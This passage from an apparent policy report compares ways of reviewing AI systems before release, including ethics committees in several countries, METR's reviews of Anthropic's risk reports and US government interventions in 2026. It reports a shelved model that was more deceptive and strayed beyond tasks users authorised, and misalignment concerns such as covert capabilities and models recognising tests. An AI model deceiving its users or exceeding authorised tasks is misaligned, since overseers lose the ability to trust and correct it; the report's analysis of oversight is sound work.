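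Members send the developer written questions before the hearing. In March 2020 a member of the West Midlands committee noticed that the legal advice on a modern slavery project seemed to come from inside the police, and wanted outside advice. The reply, published in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *26032020 EC Responses and Advice* (2020), was that the police's own legal service had written the advice and that there was no clear gain in getting another opinion at that stage. Because the exchange is public, anyone can judge whether the member's concern was justified.

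At the hearing, the developer presents the system and answers members' questions. Chinese committees need at least five members present, drawn from different fields, and may invite outside experts who advise but don't vote. It makes sense for the developer to leave before the members settle their advice, since people criticise work less freely in front of those who did it.

The committee should give advice that people can check later, such as "tell each claimant in the first letter that a program selected the claim". The office then replies to each recommendation. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*, agencies under an earlier New South Wales framework did not have to follow the committee's advice but were expected to document their reasons for rejecting it. Finally, the committee reviews the system again once it is in use.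 In China, follow-up reviews should generally be no more than 12 months apart.

### A committee for a police force

The West Midlands committee has worked longer and more publicly than most. The region's police force and its police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, have maintained the committee since 2019. Its members come from universities, industry, charities, the public sector and policing. It has met at least quarterly and has considered everything from rough ideas to finished tools, according to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, an evaluation based partly on 26 interviews.

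The clearest example of the committee's influence is Andi-Esra, an AI chatbot that answers calls to 101, the British police's non-emergency number. Over several discussions, members objected that callers might think they were talking to a person, so the force made the chatbot disclose that it was not human. They also worried about callers who couldn't make themselves understood or who needed the emergency line, so the force redesigned the system to let callers bypass the chatbot and reach a human.

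Other advice was less conclusive. The members were concerned that the stalking algorithm might produce many false positives and false negatives, and might amount to predictive policing, so they asked to see it again after further development. They supported uploading indecent images to a national database, but questioned whether police should treat children who hold images of themselves or their partners as criminals. The officer presenting the project adopted their more sensitive approach. In 2020 the committee had no advice to give on one project because the force's data team had already found it unreliable and dropped it. Members commended the team, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020). Having to explain a weak model to outsiders may encourage developers to abandon it sooner, although the minutes don't establish that this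 happened here.

Most of the evidence for the committee's success comes from the people who run it. The annual report describes changes to projects but does not count the recommendations the force accepted or rejected. An official told the June 2024 meeting that the region had faced minimal concerns about data and AI in policing as a result of the committee's work, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). This is weak evidence, since a lack of complaints might only mean that few people knew what to complain about.

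The committee's independence is also less clear than it was. In 2024-25 it updated its terms of reference, partly to strengthen its independence and partly to integrate more formally with the commissioner's office. The chief executive of that office joined the committee the same year. He can probably get advice acted on faster than an academic could, but he works for one of the people the committee advises.

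### Committees inside government

Australia and Japan have set up committees that review AI across a whole government.

| | New South Wales | Australian federal government | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12, two of them serving officials | 6, all officials | 10 |
| Main cases | High or critical risk | High risk remaining after safeguards | Generative AI projects likely to be high-risk |
| Power | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
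| Known caseload | About a dozen in the first year | One or two planned for late 2026 | First working-group case reported in January 2026 |

Edward Santow, a former national human rights commissioner, chairs the New South Wales committee. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists specialists in AI, ethics, privacy and security alongside the state's chief digital officer and an assistant police commissioner. Three of the 12 work at the same university, and no member sits as a representative of the people the systems affect.

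*NSW govt to refresh AI framework*, by Brookes, reports that the committee passed about a dozen projects in its first year, all of which needed changes first. One was a facial matching project to speed up checks on people who work with children. The changes suggest that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives, but they could also mean that agencies sent in careless first drafts. The figure would be more informative if the state published what changed and whether any project failed to pass.

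The federal committee is newer. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), whose chief executive chairs the committee, announced its members in June. They include the privacy commissioner, the national cyber security coordinator and the tax office's chief data officer. Officials know how government works and can more easily see secret material. But they will be reviewing their colleagues' projects, and the tax office might well have high-risk systems of its own to submit. With a few outside members, the committee could more easily tell a powerful department that its project is a bad idea.

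The committee can also examine serious incidents, but only after the agency involved has finished its own response. This keeps the two teams from interfering with each other during an emergency, but it also means the committee starts from the agency's account of what went wrong. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, the committee will eventually review every high-risk case and meet every six weeks, which is eight or nine meetings a year. If it reviewed three cases properly at each meeting, it could cover about 26 a year.

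In Japan, each ministry's chief AI officer reports any project they think is likely to be high-risk to the Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board. The report covers the project's purpose, safeguards and plans for quality assurance, as Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* explains. The first case a working group examined was apparently a tax chatbot for the public. According to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Second Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*, one member wanted a protocol for passing people to human staff. Another pointed out that tax law has many special exceptions, so a chatbot could mislead someone by leaving out a relevant rule even if everything it wrote was true. The same member wanted staff to know which points users were likely to have missed.

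The secretariat promised to pass the report to the National Tax Agency, which has time to act on it because the project isn't due until 2028. Other risky projects may not reach the board. According to the Digital Agency's *The 3rd Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*, a member worried in March that chief AI officers would interpret "significant impact" differently, and the secretariat replied that there were still few high-risk projects. The board sees only what the officers report, so it can't tell whether the number is low because few projects are risky.

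### China's two-stage review

In China, an ethics committee can refuse a project. Two sets of rules apply. General measures for science and technology took effect in December 2023, and CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) translates them. The government published draft AI-specific measures in August 2025, adopted the final version in March 2026 and issued it in early April. The final version took effect immediately, though the government still calls it a trial.

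The AI measures cover research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The project's leader must apply for review before the work starts, much earlier than in most pre-deployment reviews. The measures appear to require an ethics committee only if an organisation's research involves ethically sensitive areas, because they refer back to the 2023 measures, which set that condition. Geopolitechs interprets them somewhat more broadly, as requiring a committee at every university, research institute and company that develops AI. An organisation without a suitable committee must send any project that needs review to an outside service centre.

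A committee has at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, ethics and law and some people from other organisations. Under the general measures, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present. The AI measures tell members to consider six matters:

- whether the project benefits people enough to justify its risks
- whether its data and design could lead to discrimination
- whether users can control it and it copes with unusual conditions
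- whether its purpose, logic and risks are open and explainable
- whether records make it possible to trace responsibility
- whether it protects private data

The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or refuse it. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

Three kinds of AI project also need a second review by government-appointed experts:

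- systems that combine humans and machines and significantly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk

This list would probably include an app that adjusted patients' insulin doses without a doctor, but not the housing-benefit program, because an officer makes the decision there and the main harm is to a family's income.

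For the second review, the local or national authority convenes at least five experts, none of whom may have sat on the committee that approved the project. They examine whether that committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, and two-thirds of them must agree on the result. The original committee then bases its final decision on their opinion. Follow-up reviews should take place at least every six months. The general measures provide for penalties if an organisation starts a listed project without passing both stages.

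A developer may be exempt from the second review if it already has to register its system or get approval for it, as many providers of generative AI do, and that process includes ethical requirements. A popular chatbot that can influence public opinion could therefore avoid the expert panel. Whether this matters depends on how seriously the other regulator takes the ethical questions.

At the first stage, employees may be judging their own employer's project, although the rules require organisations to let committees work independently. A service centre cannot carry out both the first and second reviews of a project, but the measures don't expressly stop it from advising a company on a project and then reviewing it. A research institute under the industry ministry is preparing a centre that will both review projects and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI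 ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026).

The ministry tested the system in selected cities from 1 June to 30 November 2026. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews during the pilot, and that successful regions would get recognition and preferential funding. The cities now have to submit summary reports. As of December 2026 the measures are in force, but it is too early to tell how often the committees refuse projects. Three reviews in a province over six months would be better evidence of whether the procedure works on paper than of whether it catches bad projects.

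### Making funding depend on review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review gives reviewers influence over AI research without letting them forbid a project. It fills a gap left by the American boards that protect human research subjects, which are not supposed to consider the long-term effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. AI research can therefore pass these boards without anyone discussing its effects on society. Under the Stanford process, researchers who apply for certain AI grants include a statement about how their work could harm society and what they will do about it. The funder chooses proposals on scientific merit, and a panel from several disciplines then discusses the statements with the researchers. The researchers receive the money only after they complete the process.

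Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who designed the scheme, described its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. The panel considered 41 proposals and most often raised problems of harm to minority groups, failure to include people with a stake in the research, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit future projects.

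This is encouraging, since researchers have little reason to welcome extra paperwork. But it doesn't show that the changes prevented any harm, and people who depend on a funder may be reluctant to criticize its procedures. The timing is probably the more useful lesson. A finance ministry could similarly release the money for the housing-benefit program only after a committee had reported and the office had replied. The office would then have to take part while the plan was still easy to change.

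### Hearing the people affected

Claimants may know things the committee's specialists don't, for example, that the office's phone line closes at four or that landlords won't wait for an appeal. A committee can hear from them in several ways.

One way to consult those affected is through a standing panel. Amsterdam consulted its council of benefit recipients about Smart Check, but overrode the council's advice to stop it. Panel members learn enough over time to ask hard questions, but they may also come to represent the panel more than the affected people who have never heard of it.

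A citizens' jury brings together ordinary people for a few days to hear evidence and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two five-day juries in the UK with 18 people each. In medical scenarios, jurors preferred a more accurate system to one that could explain itself. In other scenarios, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Experts could not have worked this out from a general principle of transparency. Juries cost a lot for a single system, though, and members of the public do not necessarily represent the people it affects, such as those who depend on housing benefit.

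Open consultation is cheaper and reaches more people, but the responses tend to come from organisations with staff to write them. Japan's government gave the public three weeks in spring 2026 to comment on its revised guideline for generative AI. A member of the advisory board doubted that written comments would capture everything, and the secretariat agreed to talk directly to the affected parties, by which the member meant companies that develop language models. The government redrafted the guideline after the comments and approved it in June. Few of the taxpayers who will use the government's chatbots are likely to have read the draft, which was about procurement.

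Affected people can also sit on the committee, where they see the papers and have a say in every case. The West Midlands committee moved partway towards this in 2022, when it offered places to people with expertise in areas such as social work and vulnerable women, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *2022 03 02 EC Minutes and Advice* (2022). Such members know the problems well, but a social worker's interests sometimes differ from a client's. A single lay member among ten specialists can find it hard to speak up, so it would be better to have two or three, who are paid and briefed before each meeting.

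Advice to involve the public is easy to put off. In March 2020 a member of the West Midlands committee wrote that it was time for a police analytics project to begin its public engagement, and remarked that the point kept coming up. Five years later, the committee was still recommending more ways for communities to help design and evaluate new technology.

The welfare office could combine these methods fairly cheaply. It could interview 20 claimants whom the program flagged during the pilot, give the committee their accounts along with the error rates, and reserve two seats for people who have received the benefit. It should ask the claimants early whether they want the program at all, not only how to word the letter.

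### Late, ignored or abolished

Referring a case too late is probably the easiest way to waste an ethics committee's review. Once the welfare office has signed a three-year contract and trained its staff, members who think the program is a mistake can do little except suggest improvements. But if they see it too early, there are no test results to discuss. It is best to hold two hearings, one before the office commits money and another after the pilot. The West Midlands committee is willing to look at ideas "in principle" and then ask to see them again, which achieves much the same thing.

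Committees also take on cases they don't understand. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that the ability of review committees at Chinese institutions varies widely, and that those without a relevant specialist should at least hire an independent adviser. Liu was discussing medical research, but the same applies to a committee of lawyers and philosophers who receive 80 pages about a neural network. An adviser helps only if the members realise they need one, and a developer has little reason to point out a question the committee failed to ask.

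Even good advice may have no effect. The West Midlands annual report says that the commissioner and chief constable always give the committee's advice "due consideration", but nobody outside can verify this. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024) records that the chair asked whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings. Members can hardly press the force for an explanation if nobody with authority attends.

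It would help to require the organisation to accept or reject each recommendation publicly, with reasons, before launch. The advice would not be binding. Some organisations would reply with empty phrases, so the rule should also require a date and a named official for each change they accept.

Publishing minutes makes this easier to enforce. When someone asked West Midlands Police for details of its AI projects in December 2025, the force referred them to the committee's published papers. The main objections are that people speak less frankly when they know others will read their words, and that police or vendors may have legitimate secrets. A committee can meet most of these concerns by leaving out names and sensitive details while publishing the advice in full. Australia's federal committee plans to publish communiqués after its meetings. These will be much more useful if they name the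 systems and describe the advice than if they only list the topics.

Publication cannot protect a committee from a sponsor that wants to dissolve it. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, and no outside rule prevented the company from doing so. The employees may have been right to object to her appointment, but Google could have replaced her and kept the council.

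Public committees can be fragile too. The West Midlands committee survived the 2024 election because the sitting commissioner won and still wanted it. Fixed terms for members and a budget set for several years would make a committee harder to remove at short notice. A statute would protect it better, because the organisation would have to persuade a legislature before abolishing it. The protection would be stronger still if the statute required the organisation to consult the committee before deploying a high-risk system.

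## Writing the opinion and deciding what follows from it

After the tests and hearings, the reviewer has to write a document that others can act on. The head of the welfare office may read only the first page before deciding whether to launch the housing-benefit program, while a claimant's lawyer may read all of it two years later to find out what the office knew.

### What a usable opinion contains

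The table shows what an opinion on the housing-benefit program could contain, using the invented pilot results from earlier.

| Part | Example | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and use | Version 2.3, ranking new claims for an officer to check | Applying the opinion to a later version, or to fraud investigations |
| Conclusion | Don't launch until the office meets the conditions | Treating a list of findings as approval |
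| Evidence | Officers cleared 62 of 100 planted false flags, while others who saw the same claims without flags cleared 90 | Having to trust the reviewer's summary |
| Confidence | High that officers defer to the flags, low about how much they do so in normal work | Treating 62% as a precise measurement |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers would reject any program that selects claims by predicted error | Assuming that everyone agreed |
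| Conditions | At least 15 minutes per flagged claim, and another planted-flag test after three months | Launching with the faults still there |
| Not tested | Scanned letters, families who never appeal, and effects after the first three months | Taking silence as reassurance |

A condition should be specific enough to check later, and the reviewer should work out how much staff time it would take. At 15 minutes per claim, an officer can handle 28 flagged claims in a seven-hour day, compared with 100 under the original staffing plan. The office would need about three and a half times as many officers, or a higher threshold so that the program flags fewer claims. If the reviewer leaves this out of the opinion, the office may accept the condition and then fail to meet it without saying so.

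The reviewer should also state the level of risk separately from the strength of the evidence. "The risk is low" could mean that a team searched for months and found nothing, or that it read a developer's report in a week and saw no obvious mistake.

### METR's opinions on Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has made this distinction in several published opinions on reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. The section divides its argument into eight numbered claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reviewer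 can then identify exactly which claim is weak.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

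METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low is more useful than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, that reassurance doesn't extend to a more capable successor. Reassurance based on good safeguards might extend to a successor that has the same safeguards, if they still work.

Jurkovic and colleagues also say that their review was relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions. After seeing examples missing from the public version of the report, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check those examples, but they at least know that the unpublished evidence was less favourable.

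In an earlier opinion, METR (2026) distinguished even more clearly between a conclusion and the evidence offered for it. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

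METR published two versions of that review. The original covers the report as Anthropic first supplied it, and the second anticipates Anthropic's corrections. An appendix describes the differences. A developer may correct real mistakes in a draft but may also press for softer wording, so publishing both versions is a good way to handle its comments. Readers can compare them to see which happened.

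In October METR gained much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The first results, published on 5 November, were in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, and reporting only the first would have left out the reason to prepare.

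The new access came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it.

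The October reviewers therefore saw relatively little and published their opinion without redactions, while the November team saw far more and could show readers only a small part of it. The November conclusions are probably better informed, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any reviewer who accepts confidential material should get the same right in writing before starting.

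### A closed list of outcomes

An opinion that ends with a phrase such as "significant concerns remain" leaves the decision-maker to guess what the reviewer wants. In August 2026, De Mooy proposed that every US government review of a frontier model end in one of five outcomes.

1. Proceed. The tests found no serious problem.
2. Proceed with conditions. The developer may release the model once it has added a filter that blocks a known jailbreak.
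3. Limited deployment. Only hospitals, banks and power companies may use the model while they repair the software flaws it can find.
4. Bounded delay pending additional evidence. The developer waits two weeks while testers repeat a biology test that failed for technical reasons.
5. Restriction under an identified legal authority. The government names the law that lets it keep the model off the market.

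De Mooy would require each outcome to come with written reasons tied to published standards. A developer that objected could appeal to a different government authority. To make an appeal possible, the government would have to disclose its evidence and reasoning, apart from narrow redactions for national security, and tell the developer what it must do to get a restriction lifted.

The list suits an advisory reviewer too, except that the last outcome would become a recommendation that somebody with legal power use that power. The welfare office may also need a sixth outcome, "do not use a program for this". In the first four outcomes, De Mooy assumes that a model will eventually reach at least some users, which is realistic for a company that has spent billions on training, but an office that has only run a pilot can still abandon the project.

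De Mooy would also set a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific power to stop it. The public would get annual figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, though the technical findings could stay classified. A reviewing authority that failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could trigger a vote on whether to continue the scheme.

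### The American reviews of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which the government could access these models for up to 30 days.

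Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. It also doesn't list the conclusions the government may draw from its tests, and it creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. A developer that disagreed with a finding therefore couldn't appeal it under the order.

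Days after the signing, the administration reportedly told its testing centre, then called CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed, according to De Mooy.

The export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 followed on 12 June and also covered Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". More than 100 cybersecurity leaders sided with Anthropic in an open letter, arguing that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

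Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. These terms resemble the conditions of an ordinary opinion, but the company and the government negotiated them in private, so other developers couldn't tell which conditions they would have to meet.

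OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but began with the limited release on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. It had shared the names of its chosen partners with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as vetted by the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. By August, according to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access to models under this process, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

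The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK because the White House had asked developers weeks earlier to withhold models from AISI. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

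### Whether the American process is a licence

Critics on both sides of American politics call this licensing in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as an involuntary preapproval regime and took the Fable 5 shutdown and the limited release of GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case from the left. It argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step creates a licence. The government sets standards for the models, decides who gets early access and has told a company when it may launch, and any developer considering refusal knows what happened to Anthropic.

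The administration says the framework is voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the arrangement as stopping short of formal licensing. If the official quoted by Politico is right, the government turned to export controls only after its attempts at cooperation failed.

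Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. This is reassuring about formal permits, but export controls already have a basis in law, even if using them to take a whole service offline was a stretch. The argument also doesn't address informal pressure, where a developer agrees to wait two weeks and there is no order for a court to strike down.

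The critics are right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch it, the government asked the company to hold back, and the broad launch came after the government agreed to it. It is harder to tell whether later models have needed the same permission while the framework is secret. The Center for American Progress opposes much of what this administration does, but accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It mainly objects to one person having that power in secret. The president could, for example, give one political party early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other, though the Center offers no evidence that this has happened.

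An ordinary licence would give developers more protection, because it comes with published criteria and a decision they can challenge. Companies could also plan around it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the alternative of case-by-case interventions without clear rules as a source of major uncertainty for the industry. Businesses that build on AI models face the same uncertainty. Many discovered in June that a government order could shut off an important supplier without warning.

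The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems would become a target if they held sensitive details about models.

### When the government misses its deadline

Members of Congress introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026, after earlier bills that included the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Any law that gives the government a fixed time to review a model has to specify what happens if the government misses the deadline.

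If the developer can release the model when the review deadline passes, as De Mooy proposes, officials can't block it by doing nothing. But the public may get a model that nobody has finished testing. This is most likely when several developers launch at once or the testing centre loses staff. A developer could also use up the review time by answering questions slowly. The law could prevent this by starting the review period only when the reviewer has the final model and the access it needs, and by pausing it while the reviewer waits for the developer to answer.

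If the developer must keep waiting until the review is finished, a dangerous model can't reach the market before then, but an understaffed agency can delay a harmless one indefinitely. An official who dislikes a company could also delay its model on purpose, without ever having to give a reason that a court could examine.

Release by default seems better for most systems, provided the government can ask for one extension with written reasons. Requiring a decision before release would be safer for a model that has already shown a severe capability in early tests, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The law could still set a deadline for that decision and let the developer go to court if the government missed it.

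The Atlantic Council proposes a different rule for models that are already on sale. The government could suspend one only after making a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which would reach congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. That limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown of Fable 5, but the requirement for a written finding would have mattered much more, because the government never publicly disclosed a specific threat.

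"Broad, ongoing harm" may be too strict a test for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since the government would have to wait for the harm to begin. A test of serious and imminent risk would make more sense for such a model, though officials could abuse it more easily.

### Advisory or binding

Making a reviewer's opinions binding increases the effect of both its correct findings and its mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 models are too dangerous to release. A reviewer objects to four of those five and, wrongly, to 10 of the 95 safe ones. If its opinions are binding, one dangerous model is released and 10 safe ones are delayed. If its opinions are advisory and developers follow half of each kind of objection, three dangerous models are released and five safe ones are delayed.

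In this example, binding review prevents two dangerous releases but causes five needless delays, so it is better if a dangerous release is more than two and a half times as bad as a needless delay. That is almost certainly true for catastrophic risks, but it may well not be for a program that sorts the welfare office's post. Advisory review does better if developers can tell the wrong objections from the right ones. They sometimes can, because they know their own systems best, but they also have a commercial reason to decide that an objection is wrong.

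Advisory review is usually faster than binding review. A tester can tell a developer that a filter is weak, and the developer can fix it the same week without either of them following a formal procedure. A binding decision normally requires notice, written reasons and time for an appeal, which are worth having but slow the process down. The American experience is an exception. The binding order took effect within hours because it skipped the procedures that normally protect a company, while the supposedly voluntary process delayed GPT-5.6 by about two weeks.

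A stronger argument for keeping the reviewer's role advisory is that developers may be less candid if what they disclose can lead to enforcement. The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to review models and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to restrict them only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. It acknowledges that companies may then stop sharing information with CAISI, and suggests that the thresholds for review should not depend on what firms volunteer. That would not protect what a developer discloses during the review itself. Limited-use protection like Australia's would help, and so would a legal duty to disclose known weaknesses, with a heavier penalty for concealing a weakness than for having one.

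A binding reviewer doesn't have to please developers to keep its access, but its decisions matter more to companies, so they have more reason to lobby it, hire its staff or seek favours from the politicians above it. Whether a reviewer is binding or advisory, publishing the reasons for each decision makes capture easier to detect, because outsiders can see whether it treated similar models alike.

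Purely advisory review does worst on accountability. After a disaster, the developer can point out that government testers examined the model, and the testers can answer that they only gave advice. De Mooy notes that companies may be able to tell customers that their models "successfully completed" the 30-day review, even though nobody outside knows what success means. A binding decision at least makes somebody in government responsible for it. An advisory scheme can provide some accountability if the developer must publish a signed reply to each recommendation, as an agency might reply to an ethics committee.

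A sensible compromise is to keep most opinions advisory and let a separate body make binding decisions on a short, published list of severe risks. The developer of a model that can break into well-defended networks would then need permission to deploy it, but the welfare office could use AI to sort its post without permission.

### When a developer holds back its own model

Developers sometimes act on bad results without being ordered to. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model, and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

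Anthropic gives a similar account of its own restraint. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

These decisions were expensive, which makes them better evidence of sincerity than a published principle. They also show that internal testing can stop a launch, at least when a company expects to have a better model soon. But outsiders see only which models a company releases or holds back, not how many releases went ahead after a similar result or whether the company lowered its standard first. The tests, the pass mark and the decision all came from OpenAI itself.

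A company can also change its own rules. The critic, Nathan Calvin, had complained that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. That argument is reasonable when a rule turns out to be badly written, but a company under pressure from a competitor would also want flexibility. An outside opinion would be most useful in these cases if it covered the company's decision as well as the model. The reviewer could check whether the company had set its standard before testing, and whether the model it eventually released passed the test that the earlier one had failed.

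### How long an opinion lasts

METR's November opinion covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months before it was published. Stating this date prevents misunderstandings, but readers also need to know which later changes would make the opinion invalid. A vendor that replaces an approved simple program with a different system should need a new review, but the welfare office shouldn't need one to correct a spelling mistake in a letter.

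The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If the welfare office started using the housing-benefit program to choose people for fraud investigations, that would change the program's purpose even if the software stayed the same. Retraining the program on a new year of claims is less clear, because someone has to test the new version to see whether it still complies. The provider usually runs that first test and saves money if it finds no important change.

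The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider set them out beforehand.

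A change plan for the housing-benefit program could let the vendor retrain it each year on the same kinds of data. Each new version would have to catch at least 78% of claims with errors and wrongly flag no more than 10.5% of correct ones, in every group the reviewer had tested. Adding a source of data, changing the threshold for flagging a claim or using the program for another benefit would require a new review.

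The limits in such a plan should be relative to the version the reviewer examined. Suppose the plan instead let the vendor update the program every month, as long as each update raised the false-alarm rate by no more than half a percentage point over the previous version. The rate could rise from 10% to 16% in a year without any update breaking the rule. The vendor would also need fresh test cases for each update.

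Some important changes don't involve the software. The office might cut its staff, leaving each officer with four minutes per claim again. Somebody might publish a jailbreak for a model that had resisted every earlier attempt. Users might give a frontier model more computing power than the testers did, which could make it more dangerous than the opinion on it suggests. Neither the EU's definition nor an FDA-style plan would necessarily cover these changes, because both start from a change that the provider makes to its product.

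The opinion should therefore list outside events that reopen the review, name the person who must report them, and have an expiry date in case nobody does. A year is probably reasonable for the housing-benefit program, but a few months would be safer for a frontier model judged low-risk because nobody has yet got it to do anything dangerous.

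## Existing national schemes compared

An office that can't design its own review may want to adopt an existing one. Several governments already run or sponsor schemes for checking AI before release, but the schemes examine different things. Some test a product's answers and others inspect an organisation's procedures, and a vendor can advertise passing either kind as approval. A buyer therefore needs to know what a scheme examines, which requirements it applies, who does the checking, and whether it is compulsory before release. It also helps to know what the public can see and how many systems the scheme has reviewed.

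### China's filing of generative AI services

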